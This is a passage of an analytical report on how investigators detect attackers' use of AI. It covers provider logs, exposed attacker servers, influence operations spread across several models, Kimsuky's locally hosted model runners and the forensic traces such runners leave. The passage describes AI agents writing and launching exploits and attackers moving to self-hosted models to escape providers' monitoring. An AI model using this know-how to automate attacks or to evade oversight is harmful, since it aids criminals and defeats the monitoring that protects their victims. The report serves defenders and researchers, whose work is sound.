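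Two months later Google reported something close to that. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a system called exploit_agent that compares popular web software before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, then writes an exploit and runs it. The flaws are therefore already public, but many victims won't have installed the update. Google found the system on an exposed server, along with attack scripts and data stolen from victims.

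The evidence of who was responsible also came from the server. The attribution rests on Russian comments in the code, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). The stolen data pointed to an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not name a group or a state.

Exploit_agent used both leading closed models and models running locally. The closed models' providers could in principle have seen some of the work, but none could have seen all of it. The server showed how the parts of the work were connected.

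The security firm CloudSEK found an even fuller record when a criminal left a working directory open to the internet. The directory contained conversations with AI agents, command histories and exported databases from an operation that stole cryptocurrency credentials. CloudSEK based its findings on those files and didn't need logs from any provider.

Such discoveries weaken the case that only AI companies can explain how attackers use AI. An exposed server can reveal as much as a provider's logs, and sometimes more, because it also holds the stolen data. But researchers find one only when an attacker makes a mistake and they notice it, whereas a provider can search all its customers' activity every day. Careful attackers are less likely to make that mistake, so the exposed operations may not be representative of the most skilled ones.

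### No other catalogue settles it

No public catalogue appears to record, case by case, how investigators established that attackers had used AI. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a review of companies' reporting practices, credits Anthropic with publishing real cases, detection methods and the number of accounts it bans. It also describes an agreement to share information about threats among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That exchange is private, so the companies may know about many cases that no public list could include.

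Academic reviews often rely on the same few sources. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) bases its analysis of misuse on reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Two of its cases come from other sources: JadePuffer, the first documented ransomware operation run entirely by a language model, and a hack of Thailand's finance ministry. Several papers repeating a finding from one company's logs may look like independent confirmation, even though nobody outside the company has checked it.

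*Large Language Models (LLMs) and Generative AI in Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that comprehensive public data on malicious use remains scarce because such incidents are sensitive. Its examples include phishing emails that analysts suspected were written with AI because they were so polished and well targeted. This is weaker evidence of AI use than a log or a model's instructions found on a server, since people can write good phishing emails without AI.

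### Published cases are not a measure of misuse

Even if investigators had recorded the source of every published case, and 60% had come from provider logs, that would not mean that 60% of attackers who use AI use a monitored service, because attackers on monitored services may be easier to catch.

Published cases could fall even as more attackers use AI, as an example with invented numbers shows. In the first year, 100 attackers use AI, 90 of them on monitored services. Providers catch 30% of those 90 and publish 27 cases. Later, 140 attackers use AI, but only 55% of them, or 77, use monitored services. Providers still catch 30% of those and publish 23 cases. Published cases have fallen by about 15%, while the number of attackers has risen by 40% and the number not using monitored services has grown from 10 to 63.

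Suppose also that other investigators find 5% of those 63. They would add about three cases, and provider logs would still account for 88% of published cases. A reader judging only by these sources would think that nearly all attackers used monitored services, when almost half did not.

The relationship can be written as a formula. If *m* is the fraction of attackers on monitored services, *p* the fraction of those that providers catch, and *q* the fraction of the others that investigators catch, then:

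share of published cases from logs = *mp* / (*mp* + (1 − *m*)*q*)

If providers and other investigators catch the same fraction of attackers, a 60% share means that 60% of attackers use monitored services. But if providers catch 30% (*p*) and others catch 5% (*q*), the same share means that only 20% of attackers use them. Nobody outside the companies knows *p*, and probably nobody knows *q*, so the published record cannot show how far attackers have moved to open-weight models.

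"We can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity," John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said in September 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This is a working assumption for defenders, not a measurement, but it suggests that the named cases may be only a small part of attackers' AI use.

### Image abuse never depended on logs

The public learned about AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery mainly from what offenders shared. In October 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find and remove child sexual abuse imagery online, published *How AI is being used to create child sexual abuse imagery*. The charity's analysts had found 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in one month. They examined 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 criminal under British law. The charity warned that offenders could download everything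 they needed and produce images offline, where no one could detect it.

AI companies do contribute some evidence. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic publishes the number of reports it makes to NCMEC, the American centre that receives reports of child sexual abuse material. But a company that runs a closed model cannot report images made with a downloaded model. The charity's analysts could study those images without any company's help.

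This worked because the images were themselves illegal and offenders shared them. Analysts could collect them and judge whether AI had made them. They could not count images that offenders kept to themselves, or tell how many attempts each collected image had taken. Hackers leave less to collect because much of what they ask a model for, such as research on a target, stays on their own machines.

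### A rough estimate

The ranges below estimate the share of published cases in which provider logs are the main evidence that attackers used AI. They are judgements based on the 18 directly observed cases in Mehta and colleagues' longer list and the count of Google's May report. The range for crime also reflects the later server discoveries. The sampling error calculated above does not apply to these ranges.

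| Kind of misuse | Share resting mainly on provider logs | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State hacking | 40–80% | 4 of 5 cases in the longer list, and 3 to 6 of 8 in Google's report | Low to moderate |
| Crime, including fraud and unattributed malware | 30–70% | 7 of 11 in the longer list, neither of 2 in Google's report, and several server discoveries since | Low |
| Influence operations | 50–90% | Both cases in the longer list, and 1 of 2 in Google's report | Very low |

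The result for state hacking deserves the most confidence because each of the two sets has at least five cases. Logs are the main evidence for 80% of the cases in one set and for 38% to 75% in the other, but the sets are not fully independent because both include Google's reporting. The range for crime is lower mainly because of the exposed servers found in 2026, and a few more such discoveries could lower it further. The evidence on influence operations is just four cases. Researchers can often find the posts without help from an AI company, but they may struggle to prove that a model wrote them.

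## Influence operations that use several models or host their own

People who run influence operations have to publish what they make, so outsiders can study it even when no AI company sees the prompts. In February 2026, OpenAI described a Chinese operation that apparently relied mostly on other developers' models. OpenAI learned about it because one participant used ChatGPT to edit work reports. In September 2025, the security company Recorded Future concluded, without any provider's logs, that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was running models on its own servers.

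### What the work reports gave away

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to help. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the user's plan included negative comments on social media, complaints to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents, and posts stirring up anger about American tariffs.

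At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had gone ahead anyway. The report listed hashtags the operators had launched, including a Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for the phrase and found it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, alongside memes accusing Takaichi of far-right connections. Many of the accounts were created in late October. In November, the same memes appeared under a more natural version of the phrase. One YouTube channel had used both versions on the same video, so the operators had probably corrected their Japanese.

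None of the posts seemed to come from OpenAI's models. CyberScoop thought the group had probably prepared the campaign with a different model. But the user already had a detailed outline when ChatGPT refused, and colleagues could have finished it by hand. On one Pixiv account, four of the five cartoons were labeled as AI-generated, but the label does not identify the model.

The user had asked ChatGPT to edit other reports on what they called "cyber special operations". These described the harassment of Chinese dissidents around the world, with more than 100 tactics and activity on more than 300 foreign platforms. One draft claimed that 300 operators worked in the user's province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere.

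According to the reports, the teams used AI to monitor and profile people, translate, and write posts, mostly with open-weight models they ran themselves. One monthly report claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, a model that recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this, and the claim covers only experiments, not routine use. The public knows about the local models only because someone wanted help wording a report. If the claim is true, no AI company held the prompts from those experiments.

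### Checking the user's claims

People who report on their own work have reasons to exaggerate, so OpenAI compared the reports with what it could find online. The best matches involved details too odd to be a coincidence. The user described a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. The same phrase was in the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked in 2024 to Spamouflage, an influence network that Meta attributes to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. One X account also linked two of the campaigns. In January it insulted Li Ying, a dissident known as Teacher Li, whom the user also named as a target, and in November it posted the anti-Takaichi hashtag.

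Other matches are weaker. The user said that operators had spread fake obituaries of the dissident Jie Lijian, and such obituaries did circulate in August 2023. But Voice of America reported on them that October, so the user could have known about them without being involved. The user also claimed that thousands of bad-faith complaints had led X to restrict the account of another critic, Hui Bo. X had restricted the account, but only X can tell who complained and whether the complaints led to the restriction. The user further claimed that operators had posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident, which OpenAI had no way to check online.

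Some of the figures were unflattering to the user's unit, which makes them easier to believe. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the anti-Takaichi accounts within days. The unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 (0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments. In Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), Ben Nimmo of OpenAI called the operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained". His description may well be right, but the figures for staff and output come from a single ChatGPT account.

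### CopyCop's own servers

CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, plants false stories about Ukraine and Western politicians on websites that pose as local newspapers, political parties and fact-checkers. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) attributes the sites to John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, with support from Russian military intelligence (the GRU) and a Moscow organisation called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. The analysts counted about 300 sites created in 2025. The sites mostly carry real news that a model has rewritten, so they look established when the operators use them to plant a false story.

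The articles sometimes contained the model's remarks about its task. In February 2025, one fake American news site published a model's reply to its instructions, which mentioned a "knowledge cutoff of January 2023", the supposed end date of its training data. A story on another site, Silver City News, ended with the model's description of its rewrite as clear and concise. These remarks prove that a language model rewrote the text, but a closed model could have produced them too.

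The evidence that Dougan hosted his own models came from his servers and his own statements. In March 2025, a domain connected to him displayed a login page for Open WebUI, a chat interface that works with locally run models. He told French media in June that he did not rely on commercial APIs, and footage of an interview showed a script that called Ollama. At a round table in Moscow that January, he had complained of Western bias in AI models and mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama. He also said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to train models on. *The Washington Post* and the US Treasury had already reported that the GRU was paying for his AI servers.

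No single clue is conclusive. A login page doesn't show which model is behind it, and a script that calls Ollama may have nothing to do with the fake news sites. Dougan's own statements also call for some caution, because CopyCop has a habit of baiting researchers. It registered a parody of NewsGuard, a company that tracks it. Still, the clues all support the same conclusion, which the *Post* had reached before Recorded Future found the new evidence.

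Recorded Future had much weaker evidence for which model was used. Its analysts looked for a version of Llama with a cutoff near January 2023 and settled on a small one with a cutoff of March 2023, reasoning that the cutoff a model reports for itself is often slightly wrong. They then picked the two most popular uncensored variants on public download sites. Popularity is weak evidence of what one particular user chose, and if Dougan did train a model on TASS articles, he may have been running a version that nobody else has. The analysts also call the base model Llama 3 in some places and Llama 3.1 in another, and they describe the two variants as "likely" in use in their key findings but only "potentially" in use later on.

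Self-hosting may even have made CopyCop easier to catch. Some of the leftover text shows the model failing to produce the structured output that the operators' software needed. Recorded Future suspects that removing a model's refusals makes it worse at following instructions. Defenders can't count on these mistakes for long, since a better model or a proofreader would remove most of them.

Recorded Future could not see CopyCop's prompts, the stories its operators abandoned, or how the GRU's instructions reached them. A user like the one in the Chinese case might have revealed some of this, but Recorded Future had no such user to study.

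### Each company sees a piece

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that attackers were increasingly using several AI models in one operation, though it gave no numbers. In a Russian operation called Stop News, for example, the operators had ChatGPT write a video script in Russian, split it into two-sentence pieces, and asked for a video prompt for each piece. They then had ChatGPT translate the script into French and apparently made the videos with another company's model. OpenAI found the finished videos on YouTube and TikTok but could not tell which model had made them.

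The same report covers a Chinese-language group that used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and work on malware. The group also researched how DeepSeek could automate more of its phishing, by reading web pages to build a list of targets and then writing something likely to interest each one. OpenAI does not know whether the group built this system, or with which model. OpenAI's summary mentions an "external" API, so the group may have planned to send its prompts to a company rather than run DeepSeek itself.

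Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reported that attackers in OpenAI's cases typically planned with ChatGPT and then carried out the work with other models. That claim goes further than the evidence in the DeepSeek case, where OpenAI saw only the research.

Anthropic found similar splits in 2026. A man in Bangladesh used Claude to write at least 300 fake news stories and 1,500 image prompts. Claude does not generate images, so he probably took the prompts to other models. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a phone-surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local models, so when Anthropic banned the consultant, it cut off his engineering help but could not stop the surveillance.

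| Operation | What the AI company saw | What happened elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese "cyber special operations" | A refused plan and many work reports | The posts, and any use of local models |
| Stop News | Scripts, translations and video prompts | Video production, with an unidentified model |
| Chinese-language phishing group | Phishing emails, malware code and research on DeepSeek | Any automated phishing |
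| Fake news in Bangladesh | Headlines, stories and image prompts | Images, audio and video |
| Surveillance platform in Mali | Software design and code | The surveillance, with local models |

A single piece of an influence operation can look harmless, because many honest people also ask chatbots to translate a text or tidy up a report. OpenAI says much of the threat activity it sees falls into this "gray zone".

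AI companies can see more of an operation that uses several models by sharing what they find. OpenAI recognised an influence operation in one of Anthropic's public reports as the work of someone it had already banned. OpenAI also told Anthropic about a banned user who had returned, and the tip led Anthropic to a Claude account producing political tweets in Kenya in batches of 50. If the operators host one of the models themselves, no company has a record of its use to share. The best hope is that they mention that use to a model that a company monitors, as the Chinese user did.

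Some Chinese operators have kept using American models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups that used ChatGPT to write posts for American audiences. One blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills, and the other attacked US tariffs and technology policy. Both had to use VPNs because OpenAI blocks access from China, and both could have used Chinese models instead. OpenAI does not know why they didn't. These cases show that operators with good alternatives don't always leave ChatGPT, but OpenAI would be much less likely to notice those that left.

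OpenAI also found X accounts spreading a false story that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI's models had not generated these accounts' text, but the company could still connect them to the tariff group because they amplified the group's posts, and accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours of each other. Any researcher could have spotted that pattern on X, but only OpenAI knew that ChatGPT had written the tariff group's posts.

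### What stays public and what disappears

Operators who host their own models still need websites and social media accounts to reach anyone. Recorded Future connected CopyCop's sites through shared servers and batch registrations, including 35 American-themed sites registered on the same day. Although Anthropic had the prompts, it also used shared hosting to tie about 70 fake news sites to a single Claude customer.

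Outsiders can also measure how far a false story spreads. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT* (2025), CopyCop's claim that Ukraine's president had bought Bill Cosby's former townhouse drew 19.8 million views across 5,087 posts. Social media companies can see more because they have records of the accounts involved, and they still have those records when an operation runs a private model.

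An operation's plans, budgets and clients are much harder to find from outside. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI described a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. The user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa, and discussed projects costing up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign of these projects on the ground, so they may never have got beyond a sales pitch, but an African government preparing for an election would still want to know about them.

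The Rybar user also generated seven tweets with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. Their view counts ranged from 57 to more than 150,000. The texts were all different, so a researcher who saw only the tweets would have had little reason to link them.

The most serious influence operation OpenAI has disclosed shows how much defenders could miss. In October 2026, OpenAI reported on "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America built around a supposed research platform called the Social Research Center. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. OpenAI nonetheless rated the operation Category 5 on a six-level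 impact scale, the first it had disrupted at that level.

Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that the centre's local employees apparently had no idea they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published was the employees' own research. A watermark detector would have found nothing in it, and interviewing the employees might not have led to Russia either. If the operators had written their reports with a model on their own computer, investigators would have needed another way to find out who was in charge.

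Defenders would also lose early warning. Anthropic can often see an influence operation while people are still building it. The Kenyan tweets, for example, were groundwork for an election in 2027. The loss may be modest when measured by audience, since most of the operations Anthropic found reached few real people. Defenders would probably lose more in attribution. In one case, a planning file given to Claude named senior United Arab Emirates officials as the intended recipients of the work, a detail the published posts were designed to hide.

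Investigators sometimes get inside information in other ways. In 2023, the US Justice Department accused Chinese police officers of harassing dissidents abroad and described how they used fake accounts, disrupted livestreams and recruited an engineer at a Western communications company. Many of the same tactics later appeared in the ChatGPT user's reports. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian mercenaries, led Anthropic to an operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. Outside research can also correct AI companies' assessments. OpenAI overrated Stop News because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites, but the French agency VIGINUM and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional.

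## Kimsuky's local models and the traces such software leaves

Recorded Future learned partly from interviews with the man behind CopyCop that the operation hosted its own models. State hackers rarely give interviews, so investigators usually need evidence from the hackers' machines. In August 2026, the South Korean security firm Genians reported finding three programs for running AI models locally on infrastructure used by Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group. This is the clearest public case of state hackers setting up their own models.

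Kimsuky works under the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's military intelligence agency. *The Offline Turn*, by the pseudonymous analyst cyberwarrior76, identifies Kimsuky as Emerald Sleet, the North Korean group in OpenAI's February 2024 report.

The campaign that led to the discovery was conventional. Kimsuky emailed a shortcut file disguised as a document to diplomats, security specialists and people in the cryptocurrency business. Opening it displayed a harmless PDF while a hidden script fetched malware from GitHub. Genians spent months tracking the group's command-and-control (C2) servers and analysing their logs. The operators had also used this infrastructure to develop malware, manage stolen data and study AI, so the logs covered that work as well as the attacks.

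### What each trace proves

The logs contained traces of Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, along with programming libraries, speech-recognition software and tutorials. Some of these traces prove only that someone downloaded a file, while others prove that someone installed a program, launched it or set it up for a particular use.

| Trace in the logs | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
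| A pair of Ollama key files | Someone launched Ollama at least once | Which model it ran, if any |
| GPT4All's installer and program folder | Someone installed GPT4All | Whether anyone chatted with a model |
| GPT4All's document-search database | Someone configured the search feature, according to Genians | Which documents it covered and what anyone asked |
| Msty's installer and its component for running local models | Someone installed Msty | Whether anyone used it, and with which models |
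| Libraries for building AI agents | Someone collected them | Whether anyone built a working agent |
| Archives of the Whisper speech-recognition model | Someone obtained them | Whether anyone transcribed a recording |

Ollama creates its key files the first time it starts, which is how Genians could tell that someone had run it. However, running Ollama doesn't always mean running a model on the same machine, because the program also offers optional cloud access to larger models, according to its entry in the software directory OpenAlternative. To prove local use, an investigator would also need to find a downloaded model and a record of someone running it.

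The document-search database is the best clue to what the operators wanted. GPT4All's LocalDocs feature lets users ask questions about their own files. It finds relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Spies who have stolen thousands of documents could use it to find the valuable ones without reading them all. Genians considers the database direct evidence that the operators tried to connect documents they held to a model, but doesn't say what the documents were. They could have been stolen files, the group's own manuals or a few test pages.

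GPT4All also stores a list of models. Genians found this list but did not publish it, so the public doesn't know which models Kimsuky used. As cyberwarrior76 points out, the published evidence doesn't support claims that the models were Chinese.

The libraries suggest that the operators wanted to build AI into their own tools. LLaMaSharp, for example, lets a C# program run a local model. Other libraries help build agents, which plan several steps and use other software to carry them out. Kimsuky's malware already includes programs for .NET, the Microsoft platform that C# programs run on, so its developers would not have to learn a new language.

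The operators kept these libraries in a subfolder of "Pictures", and Genians suspects they did so to hide them. Hiding them would make sense if the computer belonged to someone else, but Genians doesn't say that it did, and the operators may just have been careless about where they saved files.

### A group still learning

Genians concludes that Kimsuky was in a research and learning stage. The firm's strongest evidence is Korean-language web pages the operators had saved, including tutorials on running a language model from C# and extracting text from audio. It found no large training datasets and no model files that appeared to come from training. So Kimsuky was learning to use existing models, and the logs show no sign that it was making or adapting its own. The report also contains no example of an AI agent carrying out part of an attack.

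Some coverage went further than the evidence. The Next Web's *North Korea's hackers are building their own AI tools* described the group as running "open models such as Ollama, GPT4All and Msty", but all three are programs for running models. OECD's *North Korean Hacking Group Uses AI Tools to Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, mentions "large language models like GPT-4", although Genians does not report that Kimsuky used GPT-4. A defender who reads these accounts might think investigators have identified the model, and waste time looking for signs of it in Kimsuky's phishing emails.

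Asia Business Daily's *Genian Analyzes North Korea's Kimsuky AI Attack Activities* reported that the group had used its local setup to analyse stolen documents and partly automate its attacks. The logs show that Kimsuky was acquiring the means to do this, but Genians gives no example of the group doing so. A Reuters story, published by Aaj TV as *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* (2026), correctly described the three programs as tools for running and managing models.

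### ChatGPT and Cursor in the same logs

Kimsuky's operators still used closed models. In one sequence, an operator typed a question in Korean about turning off the reporting feature in Microsoft Defender, the security program built into Windows. The operator then ran the question through Google Translate, pasted the English version into ChatGPT and pressed Enter. Genians repeated the translation and got exactly the same English text.

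The operators also used Cursor, an AI-assisted programming tool, to edit a document and check the results of a malware test. The libraries they collected included packages for calling OpenAI's models over the internet. Even Msty can connect to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as well as to local models, so finding it on a computer doesn't show which kind the user preferred.

North Korean hackers had used commercial services before. According to Bloomberg's *North Korean Hackers Used ChatGPT to Help Forge Deepfake ID* (2025), a suspected North Korean group used ChatGPT to help fake a South Korean military identity card for a phishing email. Genians discovered that case too, and cyberwarrior76 attributes it to Kimsuky. cyberwarrior76 also describes another North Korean group that wrote its malware with ChatGPT and Cursor and stole about $12 million in the first three months of 2026.

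Kimsuky therefore seems to have added local models to the services it already used. cyberwarrior76 calls the change a "direct, rational response" to two years of account bans. That may be part of the explanation, but someone mainly worried about OpenAI's monitoring would probably not ask ChatGPT how to disable a security feature. The operators may have chosen different tools for different tasks, using closed models for general technical questions and local ones for documents they didn't want to upload. Genians also thinks local models attract state hackers because they lower the risk of exposure.

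If operators do divide their work this way, defenders will stop seeing the most sensitive part first. OpenAI would still see a question about Microsoft Defender, but nobody outside the group would see which stolen documents it was searching or what it hoped to find. The number of North Korean accounts that AI companies ban might hardly change.

### What the keystrokes revealed

OpenAI would have received the Defender question in ordinary English, but Genians had the Korean keystrokes behind it. The log recorded those keystrokes as Latin letters, and Genians' analysts converted them back into Korean using the standard South Korean keyboard layout. North Korean hackers may use that layout too, so it is weak evidence of the typist's origin.

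The spelling is much better evidence. In other text, an operator wrote the Korean words for "site", "history" and "exposed" in the North Korean way, and kept those spellings while correcting the text with the backspace key. Someone could imitate North Korean spelling to mislead investigators, but would have had to keep it up while typing privately. Google Translate removed these spellings before anything reached ChatGPT.

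One reconstructed passage, which the operator translated into English, is a request for a detailed analysis of some material, including whether it exposes cryptocurrency wallet details, Gmail passwords or records of website registrations. It looks like a prompt for an AI model, but the log has no record of anyone pasting it into one. Genians says only that it can't rule out that someone did.

cyberwarrior76 nevertheless treats the passage as a question put to an AI system, and concludes that North Korean hackers now routinely search stolen data this way. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The operator may have sent the request to ChatGPT, a local model or an English-speaking person, or may never have sent it. If it went to ChatGPT, OpenAI could settle the question from its own records.

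The logs also contained details about the operators' computers and interests:

- The system's manufacturer appeared as "Arirang", a North Korean brand of phones and tablets. Genians does not treat this as proof, and cyberwarrior76 notes that such a label is easy to change.
- The running programs included Astrill VPN, which security companies have repeatedly linked to North Korean operators.
- The operators used a Chinese-language version of WPS Office, which also appeared in the metadata of some of the documents they sent to victims.
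- Their searches included questions about where to find Bitcoin users and how hackers exploit documents.

Genians could probably see some of these details because the operators tested their malware on their own computer. It found a record of an upload from an internal network address, in the exact format that the group's data-gathering script produces. That script collects a computer's configuration and a list of its running programs, but Genians doesn't explain what recorded the keystrokes.

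OpenAI would have had different evidence. It could have seen ChatGPT's answer, the rest of the conversation and other activity on the same account, none of which Genians published. But it would not normally see a user's keystrokes in other programs or the tutorials saved on their computer. Investigators therefore learn most when they have both the attacker's machine and the provider's logs.

### One firm's evidence

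No one outside Genians has confirmed its discovery of the local runners. The security firm Fortinet had described part of the same GitHub-based campaign in April 2026, which gives some independent support to Genians' account of the attacks. Genians also links the campaign to Kimsuky through an unusual way of disguising malware, which it had seen in an earlier attack it attributed to the group. Neither point confirms that Kimsuky set up local models. cyberwarrior76 considers the evidence credible and consistent but uncorroborated, which seems fair. Genians sells the monitoring software it recommends at the end of its report.

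A follow-up report, Genians' *Kimsuky Uses the AI Agent 'opencode' to Create Decoys*, relies on evidence that other researchers can check more easily. It examines 13 malicious shortcut files from August 2026 and 29 decoy documents that the firm downloaded from the attackers' GitHub accounts. Only 11 of the documents were distinct. Four PDFs listed opencode, an open-source AI coding agent, as the program that created them. All four had the same creation time, down to the second, and some still said "temporary value" in place of a real figure.

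Other researchers could find the same text and metadata without access to Kimsuky's servers. But the files don't show which model opencode was using or where that model ran, so they can't confirm the earlier finding about local models. Genians also suspects that AI produced some better-polished PDFs, because an automated browser had created them, but this is weaker evidence because ordinary scripts can also create PDFs this way.

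### What local runners leave behind

Genians published file and folder names from Kimsuky's software for running local models, but no chats. Two forensic studies show that investigators could learn much more from a full copy of a computer that runs such models.

In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) tested Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp on Windows and Linux. Each of the six combinations of program and operating system started on a clean virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. Murtuza copied its disk, installed the program, downloaded models and copied the disk again. Comparing the two copies showed what the software had added. Monitoring tools also recorded which files each program read or changed.

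The main experiment used ten scripted prompts, ranging from simple questions to requests for code. Some contained unusual keywords that Murtuza could search for later. After shutting down each machine normally, Murtuza tried to recover the conversation from the disk. The results depended mostly on the program.

| Program | How people use it | What Murtuza recovered from disk | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
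| LM Studio | Through a chat window | All ten prompts and replies, with times and the model's name | Nothing from the test conversation |
| Ollama | From the command line or through another program | All ten prompts typed at the command line | The replies |
| llama.cpp | Mostly from the command line | Prompts included in the command that started the program | Prompts typed during an interactive session |

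Ten prompts are probably enough to test whether a program saves prompts, because a program usually handles each one the same way. The results depend more on the software's version and settings. Murtuza installed the software in August 2025, and later versions may store data differently. The Ollama history file also leaves out prompts sent by other programs, so it would not normally include those from a hacking tool.

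Prompts that never reach the disk may still be in the computer's working memory while the model is running. Murtuza copied the memory during the chats and argues that this may be the only source for interactive llama.cpp sessions, but doesn't say how many prompts it yielded. Murtuza also captured network traffic, again without giving recovery figures. Network records could help show that someone had downloaded a model, but an outside network monitor can't record a prompt that stays on one computer.

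*LangurTrace* (Jeong, Lee and Park, 2025) examined six applications on Windows, including all three that Genians found, by repeating each action at least 50 times and recording which files changed. GPT4All saved each conversation in a file that also contained any documents the user had uploaded. Msty stored its conversations in a single database, with the time of each message and the name of the model. Ollama left the chat history to the program the user chatted through, but its own log recorded model downloads and the time of each request.

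Investigators can sometimes recover what a user has deleted. In tests, Jeong and colleagues found all 50 uploaded files deleted in Msty still on the disk, and they could still identify all five deleted models from Ollama's log. They released a free tool, also called LangurTrace, that collects these records into a readable report.

These findings suggest that investigators could have answered many of the open questions with a full copy of the Kimsuky machine. GPT4All's chat files might have shown which documents the operators searched, and Ollama's log might have identified their models. Genians doesn't say whether it had these files.

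### A checklist for investigators

The two studies point to the following places to look. Memory comes first because its contents disappear when the computer shuts down.

| Where to look | What it may establish |
|---|---|
| Working memory | Prompts and replies from a session still running |
| System logs of launched programs | That someone ran a local runner, and when |
| Installers and program folders | Which runners someone downloaded or installed |
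| Model files and download records | Which models were available, and where they came from |
| Chat files and databases | Prompts, replies, times and the model used |
| Command histories | Prompts and settings typed at the command line |
| Uploaded files and document caches | Which documents the user gave to a model |
| The runner's server logs | When other programs used the model, and sometimes from which computers |
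| Saved API keys | Which closed services the user could also reach |

A model file can help investigators even if its name is misleading, because many local models use a format called GGUF, which describes the model's family, size and compression at the beginning of the file. Murtuza explains that investigators can use these details to check whether the model could have produced a text they found. They still need a chat record or similar evidence to show that it did, because people often download models they never use.

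LM Studio's document cache may contain readable text from files that are no longer on the computer. This could help a company whose data has been stolen, because victims' own records often show only that a large amount of data left the network. If investigators found the company's contracts in an attacker's cache, they would know that the attacker had them and had probably asked a model about them.

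Investigators can identify a provider from a saved API key, and the key may lead them to the provider's logs. Jeong and colleagues suggest giving recovered keys to the provider as part of a formal request for its records. They warn that the provider may not have kept the conversation, because many local applications store the history themselves and send it again with each request.

Some of these checks also work on a defender's own network, where an attacker might install a runner on a hacked computer. Splunk's *Local Llms* provides sample Windows logs of local AI software starting up, which security teams can use to test their alerts. Plenty of employees try local models out of curiosity, so an alert doesn't prove an attack, but it would be much more suspicious on a server that has no reason to run one.

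### Getting to the machine

Murtuza assumes that investigators have legal authority to copy the suspect's disk and memory, and that the suspect is not a highly capable state hacker. Neither assumption fits Kimsuky well. Foreign police can't search an office in Pyongyang, and Kimsuky's operators have more reason than most people to protect their files. So the recovery rates from these experiments are best treated as what investigators can hope for from an ordinary seized computer.

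Investigators have sometimes reached state hackers' machines in other ways. DomainTools' *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* describes leaked data from an operator known as "Kim", including a history of typed commands. According to cyberwarrior76, the leak, which became public in August 2025, contained almost nothing about AI. That might mean Kimsuky took up AI quickly over the following year, but the data came from only one operator, whose colleagues may already have been using AI.

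Defenders can also learn from attackers' mistakes and from arrests, but they cannot plan on either. One attacker left a server open, which revealed a hacking agent running on DeepSeek, and the security firm Cisco Talos has collected prompt logs that commercial AI tools left behind. Police can also seize computers when they can arrest a suspect.

Evidence from an attacker's machine also tends to arrive late. The test upload in Kimsuky's logs apparently dates from 13 March 2026, and Genians published its findings almost five months later, in August, though it may have warned some victims privately before then. Anthropic, by comparison, began warning GTG-1002's targets within ten days of detecting the group. Genians could follow Kimsuky's experiments only while it had access to the logs. If the operators have since built a working tool on another machine, investigators may not find out until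 the operators make another mistake.

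## A DeepSeek hacking agent exposed by its own server

In a hacking campaign from the spring of 2026, the hacker's AI agent accidentally put its files on the open internet. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, read them, and that is how defenders found out what the hacker was doing. They learned nothing from DeepSeek, although it had received the hacker's prompts, whereas no AI company held any prompts that Kimsuky's operators may have typed into their local models.

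The hacker goes by knaithe and KnYuan. Unit 42 describes them as a Chinese speaker in Zhuhai, in southern China, who opportunistically exploits known software flaws. The attribution rests on knaithe's GitHub activity, especially a project called 1DayNews. This program collects announcements of serious flaws from 17 sources, uses DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones, and sends alerts through Telegram.

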